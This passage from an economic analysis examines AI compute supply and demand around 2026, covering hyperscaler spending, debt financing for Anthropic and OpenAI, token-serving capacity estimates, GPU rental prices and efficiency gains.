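Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so most of the five-year delay comes from Epoch AI's assumption that the delays accumulate.

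Epoch AI was unsure how long the added delay would be. Companies in a hurry can shorten lead times, as xAI did when it completed Colossus 1 in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up the schedule. Investors might also find ways to judge returns without waiting for a product. Epoch AI thought the delay could plausibly be as short as four months per tenfold increase, and was confident only about the direction of the effect.

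Growth in compute spending has sped up so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, well above the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had used as its starting point. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Developers have avoided long waits for new data centres by renting existing ones. Anthropic operates at a scale where new buildings should take years, but it could rent xAI's finished data centre instead. Renting is quick at any scale, as long as someone else has spare capacity.

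Investors also needed less persuading than Epoch AI expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's sales rose sharply, without waiting for returns on the previous round of investment, though most of them had guarantees from larger companies.

The growth in spending may also overstate the growth in compute, because hardware has become more expensive. The prediction has been tested for only a year and a half, while the longest delays it predicts last four or five years. But the record does rule out a slowdown in the developers' spending by late 2026.

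Spending can't quadruple every year for long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $640 billion, nearly as much as all the hyperscalers together are investing in 2026. With AI capital spending already near $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI judged that making chips fast enough to sustain the leading developers' growth would require "dramatic economic changes".

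### Who is paying

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies, known as hyperscalers. Their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth after that until 2030. If they are right, the world's stock of AI chips will keep growing, but each year's additions will increase only as chips deliver more computing per dollar. But these forecasts may prove unreliable. Between January and July 2026, the consensus forecast for that year rose from roughly $485 billion to about $730 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported.

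Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also signed contracts committing them to more than $3 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The total covers payments over as long as 30 years and includes some content licences and parts for consumer gadgets, so it is a poor guide to spending in any one year.

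The leases commit the companies to data centres but don't yet appear as debts in their accounts, because accounting rules generally have a company record a lease as a liability only when it can use the building. Murugaboopathy found in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* that in August the five companies' unstarted leases came to almost four times the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Oracle looked the most exposed. It had promised $260 billion, mostly under leases of 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that its customers' contracts may not last as long as the leases.

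Until recently the companies could pay for construction out of their own income. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and early 2026 their capital spending grew about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet was expected to reach that point in early 2027 but did so about nine months sooner. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* reported that this was a first in the company's 22 years on the stock market. In the next quarter Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Meta and Oracle have also reported negative free cash flow, while Microsoft's is still positive.

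A profitable company can have negative free cash flow, because it pays for a data centre up front but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts. But it needs outside money to keep expanding, so the pace of construction depends on lenders and shareholders.

### Could money run short before chips do?

Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt, of which $34.5 billion went to a company created to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is last in line for repayment and carries 8.5%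 interest. Lenders provided a further $15.2 billion for the five data centres, where Google partly guarantees the rent.

These deals show that lenders will finance an AI developer if a stronger company shares the risk. They also concentrate the risk, because if demand for AI falls, Broadcom will lose chip sales and have to pay out on its guarantee at the same time.

Money became harder to raise in the autumn. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reported that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's credit, and a lender at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit for technology companies. Shares in AI companies also fell. Alphabet's dropped 10% after its October results, when it said it would spend significantly more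 in 2027. When its share price falls, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. This matters for Meta, which plans to sell $95 billion of new shares.

The Information went further, describing capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. It drew on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips without an advertising or software business to pay for them. Bank of America's analysts, whom Ma also cites, saw ample capital for borrowers with strong credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. Both views can be right because they concern different borrowers.

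OpenAI is in a weaker financial position than Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August. Its compute budget for 2026, however, is about $50 billion, before staff and other costs. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, more than it was spending on compute in the third quarter. A bad year for fundraising would therefore hurt OpenAI's expansion first.

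A shortage of money would not necessarily reduce the total amount of AI compute. While chips and memory are scarce, hardware that one company can't afford goes to another, so the shortage mainly affects who gets it. Money limits the industry as a whole only when all the buyers together can't pay for everything that suppliers can make. Hardware prices would then fall, and the remaining money would buy more. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so cheaper memory would considerably soften the effect of having less money.

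For 2027, chips and memory still look like a tighter limit than money, since suppliers expect to sell all they can make, but the difference may be small. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year, while analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by only about 40% in 2027. For Nvidia to meet its forecast, the hyperscalers will have to spend more than analysts expect, as they have before, or give Nvidia a larger share of their budgets. Otherwise, much of the growth will have to come from smaller cloud companies and AI developers, for whom money is already tight.

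After 2027, money could easily become a tighter limit than chips. New chip factories will begin to open, while the hyperscalers will depend more on outside money than ever before. If investors turn cautious in 2027, this would have little effect on data centres already under construction, but it could prevent many of those due in 2029.

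## Is demand for AI computing outrunning supply?

Whether the industry is building too little or too much depends on how much AI computing its customers want. Order books overstate demand because buyers reserve more than they need. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared supply and demand more directly by estimating how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce, how many tokens customers might want, and how fast each was growing. Chip rental prices provide a separate check because they rise when buyers compete for too few chips.

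### How fast is capacity growing?

At the start of 2026, all the AI chips sold to date had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is a better sign of how fast the industry is expanding now. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and developers rushed to follow ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, according to Epoch AI.

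When additions to the stock of AI chips grow more slowly, growth in the stock itself slows gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so if it ended the year at 15 million H100-equivalents, about 10 million of those were new. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027. Ignoring chips that fail or are retired, the stock would then grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Its growth would therefore slow towards 2.5-fold a year even without a new shortage.

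Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the evidence for this is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had booked no sales of them by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By comparison, on the figures above, the whole industry added about 2.5 million in an average quarter of 2025.

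H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which is only part of what a chip needs to serve users. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li of Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their combined peak speed grew 2.6-fold, while their combined capacity to run software agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Because a chip must read so much stored context, its capacity to handle these requests depends heavily on the size and speed of its memory and on its links to other chips.

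Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100 and H200, improved most in these respects. By Li's index, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, does the work of eight H200s, although its lead in peak speed is much smaller. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for running AI agents.

Capacity for agents will probably grow more slowly from here. Li's model gives the next generation only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, so the eightfold jump won't repeat. The slowdown is already visible in new sales. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. The index leaves out software. In Epoch AI's test with Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed. If older chips fall equally short, the 4.6-fold growth rate still holds, but if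 software for the newest chips is less mature, that rate is too high. The index also counts chips from the time of sale, including any still waiting for a data centre with power.

### How many tokens can the chips produce?

For its May estimate, Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran only Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Those chips, about 3.4 million in 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. In the simplest case, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens.

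A rack processes all 8,000 tokens of a prompt together, so it fetches the parameters from memory only once. With 870 users at once, the arithmetic takes about 870 milliseconds and the memory traffic about one. When the rack writes the answers, memory traffic takes longer than arithmetic, because the rack fetches the parameters again for each of the 1,000 tokens. Those fetches take 868 milliseconds in all, and reading stored results adds about half a millisecond per user. For 870 users, memory traffic totals about 1.3 seconds, against less than half a second of arithmetic.

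Providers therefore do both at once, reading new prompts while they write answers to earlier ones. The rack then takes as long as the slower of the two totals. For a batch of B users:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory)

The whole batch shares the fixed 869 milliseconds. With 100 users, the rack produces 100,000 tokens in 919 milliseconds, or about 109,000 a second. With 870 users it produces about 667,000 a second, so each token takes about a sixth as much rack time. Beyond 870 users, the speed of arithmetic limits the rack, and extra users only slow everyone down.

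Tests on real machines show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for Nvidia's new Rubin racks in hardware tests run by MLCommons, an industry group. With five requests at a time, a system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests it produced 48,928, 61 times as many, but only 32 for each user, and the slowest tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for the first word. A provider can therefore get more from the same chips by making customers wait, so capacity depends partly on how much delay customers will accept. Epoch AI set the minimum speed at 35 tokens a second for each user.

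Real racks also run well below their theoretical speed. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of a near-identical Kimi model and got the best fit by assuming that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. Those assumptions cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. Both figures include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. At the lower speed, the 27,000 GB200 racks could produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to 20 billion.

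Longer prompts reduce it drastically:

| Length of prompt (answer of 1,000 tokens) | Output tokens per second | Prompt tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 64 billion |

Between the first row and the last, prompts become 16 times longer and output falls 40-fold. Most of the fall occurs because the chips must process 16 times as much text for every answer. They also process each token more slowly, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so this part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. Each user's stored results also grow, from 280 megabytes to about 4.5 gigabytes, so the chips can serve fewer users each time they read the parameters.

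The figure for the longest prompts is probably too low for software agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole prompt from scratch. An agent usually sends the same long conversation many times, adding a little at each step, and the provider can store earlier results instead of computing them again. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that single-exchange tests miss this reuse, and that storing long conversations strains HBM, forcing providers to move some of the data to slower memory. Reuse therefore saves a lot of arithmetic but makes memory, already the scarcest part, more important. Li's index includes this reuse because it starts with the context already stored.

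### How much do customers want?

Nobody has a direct measure of demand. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompt tokens, which is four times Google's traffic. If there are eight prompt tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those are output tokens, less than 3% of the 20 billion a second that the Blackwell chips could produce. If prompts are 128,000 tokens long, about 39 million are output tokens, or 8% of the 500 million a second that the chips could produce with prompts of that length.

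So the chips could have handled all the world's recorded traffic many times over if every request had gone to a model of Kimi's size. They were still scarce, partly because developers use so many for research and the best models are probably larger than Kimi. Capacity also has to cover the busiest hour of the day, so chips are partly idle at night.

Epoch AI based its estimate of potential demand on programmers, who use AI most heavily. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about 1 million output tokens per person per day if prompts average 25,000 tokens. At that rate, 14 million engineers would need nearly 200 million output tokens a second.

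For the upper end, Epoch AI used reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi's prices, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens, and 14 million engineers spending that much would need 4 billion tokens a second. But $300 is a spending limit, and few engineers probably reach it every day. Those who do may well choose a more expensive model. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, $300 buys 5 million output tokens, which lowers the total to about 800 million a second.

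Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget by April, after about 5,000 engineers took up Anthropic's Claude Code, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). That cap is about a quarter of Apple's allowance over a working month. Uber's engineers clearly wanted more tokens than the company was willing to buy, but only tokens that someone will pay for count as demand.

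Demand is also growing very fast. Google's traffic and Exponential View's total both grew about tenfold in a year. Use inside the AI companies may be growing even faster. *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, but this work runs on the same chips that serve customers.

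### When would demand overtake supply?

Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, roughly in line with total computing power. Memory speed is growing somewhat faster, at 4.1-fold. If demand grows tenfold, it gains on supply by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9, every year. The time until demand overtakes supply is then:

years = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4)

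The supply estimates are for the end of 2025 and the demand estimates for about May 2026. Five months of growth at 3.4-fold a year raises supply by about two-thirds. Three pairs of starting values, in output tokens per second, give very different answers:

| Length of prompt | Supply in May 2026 | Demand in May 2026 | Demand overtakes supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 33 billion | 200 million | early 2031 |
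| 25,000 tokens | 10 billion | 800 million | autumn 2028 |
| 128,000 tokens | 830 million | 4 billion | before May 2026 |

The bottom row is the most alarming, but its demand estimate assumes prompts of 25,000 tokens, while its supply estimate assumes prompts of 128,000. If Meta's prompts were 128,000 tokens long, its 60 trillion tokens would include far fewer answers, and 14 million engineers working at Meta's rate would need only about 30 million output tokens a second. Demand would then overtake supply in mid-2029.

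The starting values matter less than they seem to. Because the gap closes by a factor of almost three every year, a threefold error in supply or demand moves the date by only about a year. The assumptions that matter most are:

- Growth in demand. If demand grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the date in the middle row moves from 2028 to late 2032.
- The size of the models. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as profit and that Kimi's maker earns almost nothing, which still leaves a nearly fourfold difference in cost. If all demand were for models that expensive to run, every date would come about 15 months earlier.
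- The share of chips that serve customers. Epoch AI assigned all the Blackwell chips to inference and left out all the others. Reserving half of the Blackwell chips for research brings the dates forward by about eight months, while adding the rest of the world's AI chips pushes them back by up to ten. The two errors roughly cancel.
- The reuse of stored prompts. Epoch AI ignored reuse in its supply estimate but assumed, when it converted Apple's budget into tokens, that 80% of prompt tokens were reused. This makes supply look too small compared with demand, especially for long prompts.

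The tenfold growth in demand is also the weakest number in the calculation, because it measures only the tokens that providers delivered. Providers must have increased their output tenfold while their hardware grew much less, which they could do only by serving smaller models, running models more efficiently or using idle chips. Traffic could keep growing tenfold without a shortage if they can continue to do this. Otherwise, demand for the largest models will exceed capacity first, and growth in recorded traffic will slow just when the shortage is worst.

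### What do chip rental prices show?

Companies that don't own AI chips can rent them by the hour. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, because newer chips do more work for the money. H100 and B200 rents did fall in the first quarter of 2026, to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). They began to recover in April and May. The hourly price of a B200, an early Blackwell chip, peaked at $6.11 on May 30, then fell 31% to $4.22 in three weeks. finanzen.at attributed much of this drop to higher costs for AI users, including Anthropic's decision to charge its subscribers full rates for agent tools.

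Rents then recovered. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the price tracker Ornn, reports that by October they were 160% higher than in January for the H200, 120% higher for the B200 and 35% higher for the H100. Other trackers show a smaller rise for the B200. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), Silicon Data's B200 price rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, though its H100 price also rose sharply, from just under $2 to nearly $3. In late November, Ornn's H200 price was $6.53, more than the newer and faster B200 had cost at its peak in May. So at January's prices, buyers wanted considerably more computing than was available, even though the stock of chips was more than doubling each year.

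In November, the market showed signs of easing for the first time since June. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% that month, many of them for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. SpaceX, which now rents out the data centres that xAI built, cut its hourly rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12. It was also offering 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour because Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease on them, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

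Then, in early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups had rented too much capacity and were quietly trying to rent it out. Its sources were brokers who arrange such deals, one of whom described a well-known start-up that was reselling computing power even though its AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, explains that even a healthy company can end up with idle servers because developers signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and keep paying after a training run ends. The Information had also reported that prices for multi-year leases had fallen sharply.

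Weak demand is only one of several possible explanations. Three price trackers still showed fairly stable rental prices, so the chips may have been held by the wrong companies, according to a TechCrunch analysis summarised by 聯合新聞網. But those trackers mostly cover smaller cloud companies, not the hyperscalers that account for most of the market. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX's price cut brought small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The same article reported that new American export rules had left spare capacity in some Asian markets.

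Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising, sometimes steeply, for large clusters with fast connections. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk benefits if customers believe that large clusters are scarce. But SpaceX was also looking for GB300s to rent for its own chatbot, Grok, and wanted only machines that were already running, so it was short of chips itself.

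Shortages and spare capacity could plausibly exist at the same time, because some of the spare capacity is of little use to the developers who are shortest of chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and a start-up's few hundred spare chips are no substitute. Even serving a very large model takes whole racks of chips.

The known surplus is also small. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the 50,000 H200s come to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.3% of the world's stock at the start of 2026. Spare capacity existed even before prices rose. According to internal documents described in TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, xAI used less than half of its Colossus data centre in the previous year. Some of the extra supply in 2026 came from leasing such idle capacity to Anthropic and Google rather than from new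 chips.

Customers' spending is a stronger reason to doubt that demand is still outgrowing supply. TechCrunch cited data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, and Ramp, which handles business payments. Both datasets suggested that spending on AI had levelled off, partly because customers did not use enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices. OpenRouter's token count had still been climbing in October. Both findings can be true if customers are getting more tokens for the same money, but then token counts overstate the growth in what they are willing to pay for. However, OpenRouter and Ramp each cover only part of the market, and the June fall in rents had also looked like a turning point before prices rose to new highs.

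## How do AI companies cope with too little hardware?

Anthropic earned 14 times as much revenue in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier but spent less than four times as much on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It was short of hardware and grew very fast anyway. Optimists expect other companies to manage the same way, by four main means:

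| What the company does | Effect on world supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves capacity years ahead | Little at first, but long contracts help pay for new factories and data centres | The company must pay even if demand falls |
| Rents from competitors | None, unless the chips were idle | The competitor may want the chips back |
| Buys chips from other designers | Small | Every designer needs the same wafers, packaging and memory |
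| Serves each request with less hardware | Existing chips do more work | Cheaper tokens attract more use |

### Reserving capacity years ahead

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. In return, Anthropic gets a claim on computing capacity, including a campus that Amazon dedicated to Anthropic's models.

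EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in November, Anthropic put its total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year, it would need roughly $100 billion in that year, so it would have to obtain about 30% of that compute at shorter notice. Anthropic says short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

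OpenAI's published totals for computing spending mix plans with contracts. The company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Another July report put the plan at $750 billion by 2030 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Bernstein analysts calculated that OpenAI's disclosed contracts add up to $614 billion by 2030 if every project finishes on time (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*), which is $136 billion less than the lower July figure.

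These contracts are risky because the payments are largely fixed, while the AI company's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, so its revenue has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

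Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. If those expectations are realistic, demand will exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. Some of Anthropic's shortage therefore results from deliberate caution, which it would hardly need if it could buy plenty of capacity at short notice.

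A reservation for 2027 mostly takes capacity from another buyer, because the factories that will make the chips already exist, but one for 2029 can add to world supply if it leads someone to build another factory. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first $35 billion covers one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion at that price. It's far from certain that lenders will provide that much.

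### Renting from competitors

In May 2026, Anthropic made a deal worth up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That was more than it had spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying well above the usual price. By October, further deals had raised the potential total to $120.5 billion through 2029. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, the rent comes to about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

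Renting chips is quick, but unless the owner had left them idle, as xAI had, it only changes who uses them and doesn't add to the world's useful supply.

After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice. This helps Anthropic if demand weakens, and the company has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on 50,000 older chips. However, SpaceX could also take back capacity that Anthropic would need a year or more to replace.

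Anthropic's regular suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might put their own needs first, or learn about its plans from the capacity it orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google has already turned away cloud revenue to keep chips for DeepMind. In response, Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases hardware and data centres through partners instead of buying cloud services. This reduces its dependence on competitors' clouds, but Anthropic still has to get the chips.

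### Buying chips from other designers

Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for about a decade. It owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to TPUs. Google now also sells TPUs to other developers, and SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million.

Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and chips from Nvidia and AMD. Software written for one kind of chip does not run well on another without a lot of work, so Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns each job to a suitable chip. It can therefore buy whatever chips are available, and no single supplier can delay all its work.

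OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, which Broadcom has begun to ship. The Information reported in August that OpenAI says the chip is better than Nvidia's Blackwell, although Nvidia was by then moving on to Rubin. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that Google's newest TPU at least matches Rubin. His company sells the TPU, so independent tests would be more reliable.

Alternative chips help a single developer much more than they help the industry. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same supply of advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A new design adds to world supply only to the extent that it gets more work out of the same materials. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Most of the growth therefore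 came from making more chips, though each was also about a fifth more powerful on average.

Competition can also lower the price of chips, although lower prices do not increase the number available. SemiAnalysis argued that TPUs offer such good value that a customer gains from adopting them "even before turning one on", presumably because the customer can then bargain with Nvidia.

### Serving each request with less hardware

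A provider can also change the model or the software so that each answer takes less arithmetic or memory traffic. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's calculations, illustrates several of these methods.

Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 64 billion operations, 31 times fewer than the 2 trillion needed by a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. The true gain is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match Kimi with far fewer than a trillion parameters. The whole model also still has to fit in memory. When Kimi serves hundreds of users at once, their tokens use different parameters, so the chips have to read nearly all of them at each step.

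AI companies can reduce memory traffic by storing a model's parameters at lower precision. Kimi stores each parameter in 4 bits, so the model fills 500 gigabytes. At 16 bits, a common format for training, it would fill 2,000 gigabytes and take four times as long to read. Rounding the parameters introduces small errors, and the answers get worse if the precision falls too far. Further savings are also limited, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

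Kimi also compresses the intermediate results it stores for each user, known as attention memory. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to compare a new token with earlier ones. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because the chips' arithmetic units would otherwise be partly idle while generating answers.

Speculative decoding uses the same idle time to check a small model's drafts. It can triple the speed of writing answers but doesn't help with reading prompts, so Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times. It stops helping once arithmetic becomes the limit. Because several of these methods relieve the same bottleneck, their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

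Finally, a provider can send easy requests to a cheaper model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found that users paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, about a thirteenth as much. Suppose that prices reflect hardware use and that 60% of tokens can move from the expensive model to the cheap one. Hardware use then falls to 0.4 + 0.6/13, or about 45% of the original, so the same hardware can serve about 2.2 times as many tokens. Even if the cheap model used no hardware, that figure could not exceed 2.5, because the other 40% of tokens would still need the expensive model. A hard request that looks easy may also be sent to the cheap model and get a worse answer.

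Anthropic's accounts suggest that such savings can be large. Its cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose 14-fold, so revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold. But revenue doesn't measure how many tokens were served. Some of the improvement must have come from better-paying customers and fuller use of chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that the shortage itself probably held serving costs down.

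### How much must efficiency improve?

If token demand grows faster than hardware capacity, efficiency has to make up the difference:

required growth in efficiency = growth in demand ÷ growth in capacity

Epoch AI's figures from May imply that efficiency must improve by 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9-fold a year, for supply to keep up with demand. If it improves by less and no idle capacity is left to absorb the difference, providers have to raise prices or ration. For example, if efficiency only doubled each year, demand would outgrow supply by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and after two years customers would want more than twice as many tokens as providers could serve.

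The required rate depends heavily on the inputs. The capacity figures below are the growth in raw computing power to mid-2026, Epoch AI's estimate from May, and the growth in capacity for software agents to mid-2026.

| Growth in demand | Capacity grows 2.6-fold | Capacity grows 3.4-fold | Capacity grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Tenfold | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Efficiency appears to be improving much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year for the best-value models. They multiplied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a test. This matters because a newer model may cost less per token but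 generate many more tokens before it answers.

Neither figure can be compared directly with the 2.9, because prices also fall for reasons other than efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues separated out some of those reasons for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Overall, prices fell 5.3-fold a year. They fell 4.6-fold among open models, which leave little room for large profit margins because any cloud company can offer them. Cheaper hardware explained part of that decline, and the sum already counts better hardware as growth in capacity. With the hardware effect removed, the decline was about 3.2-fold, and 3.3-fold on a mathematics test.

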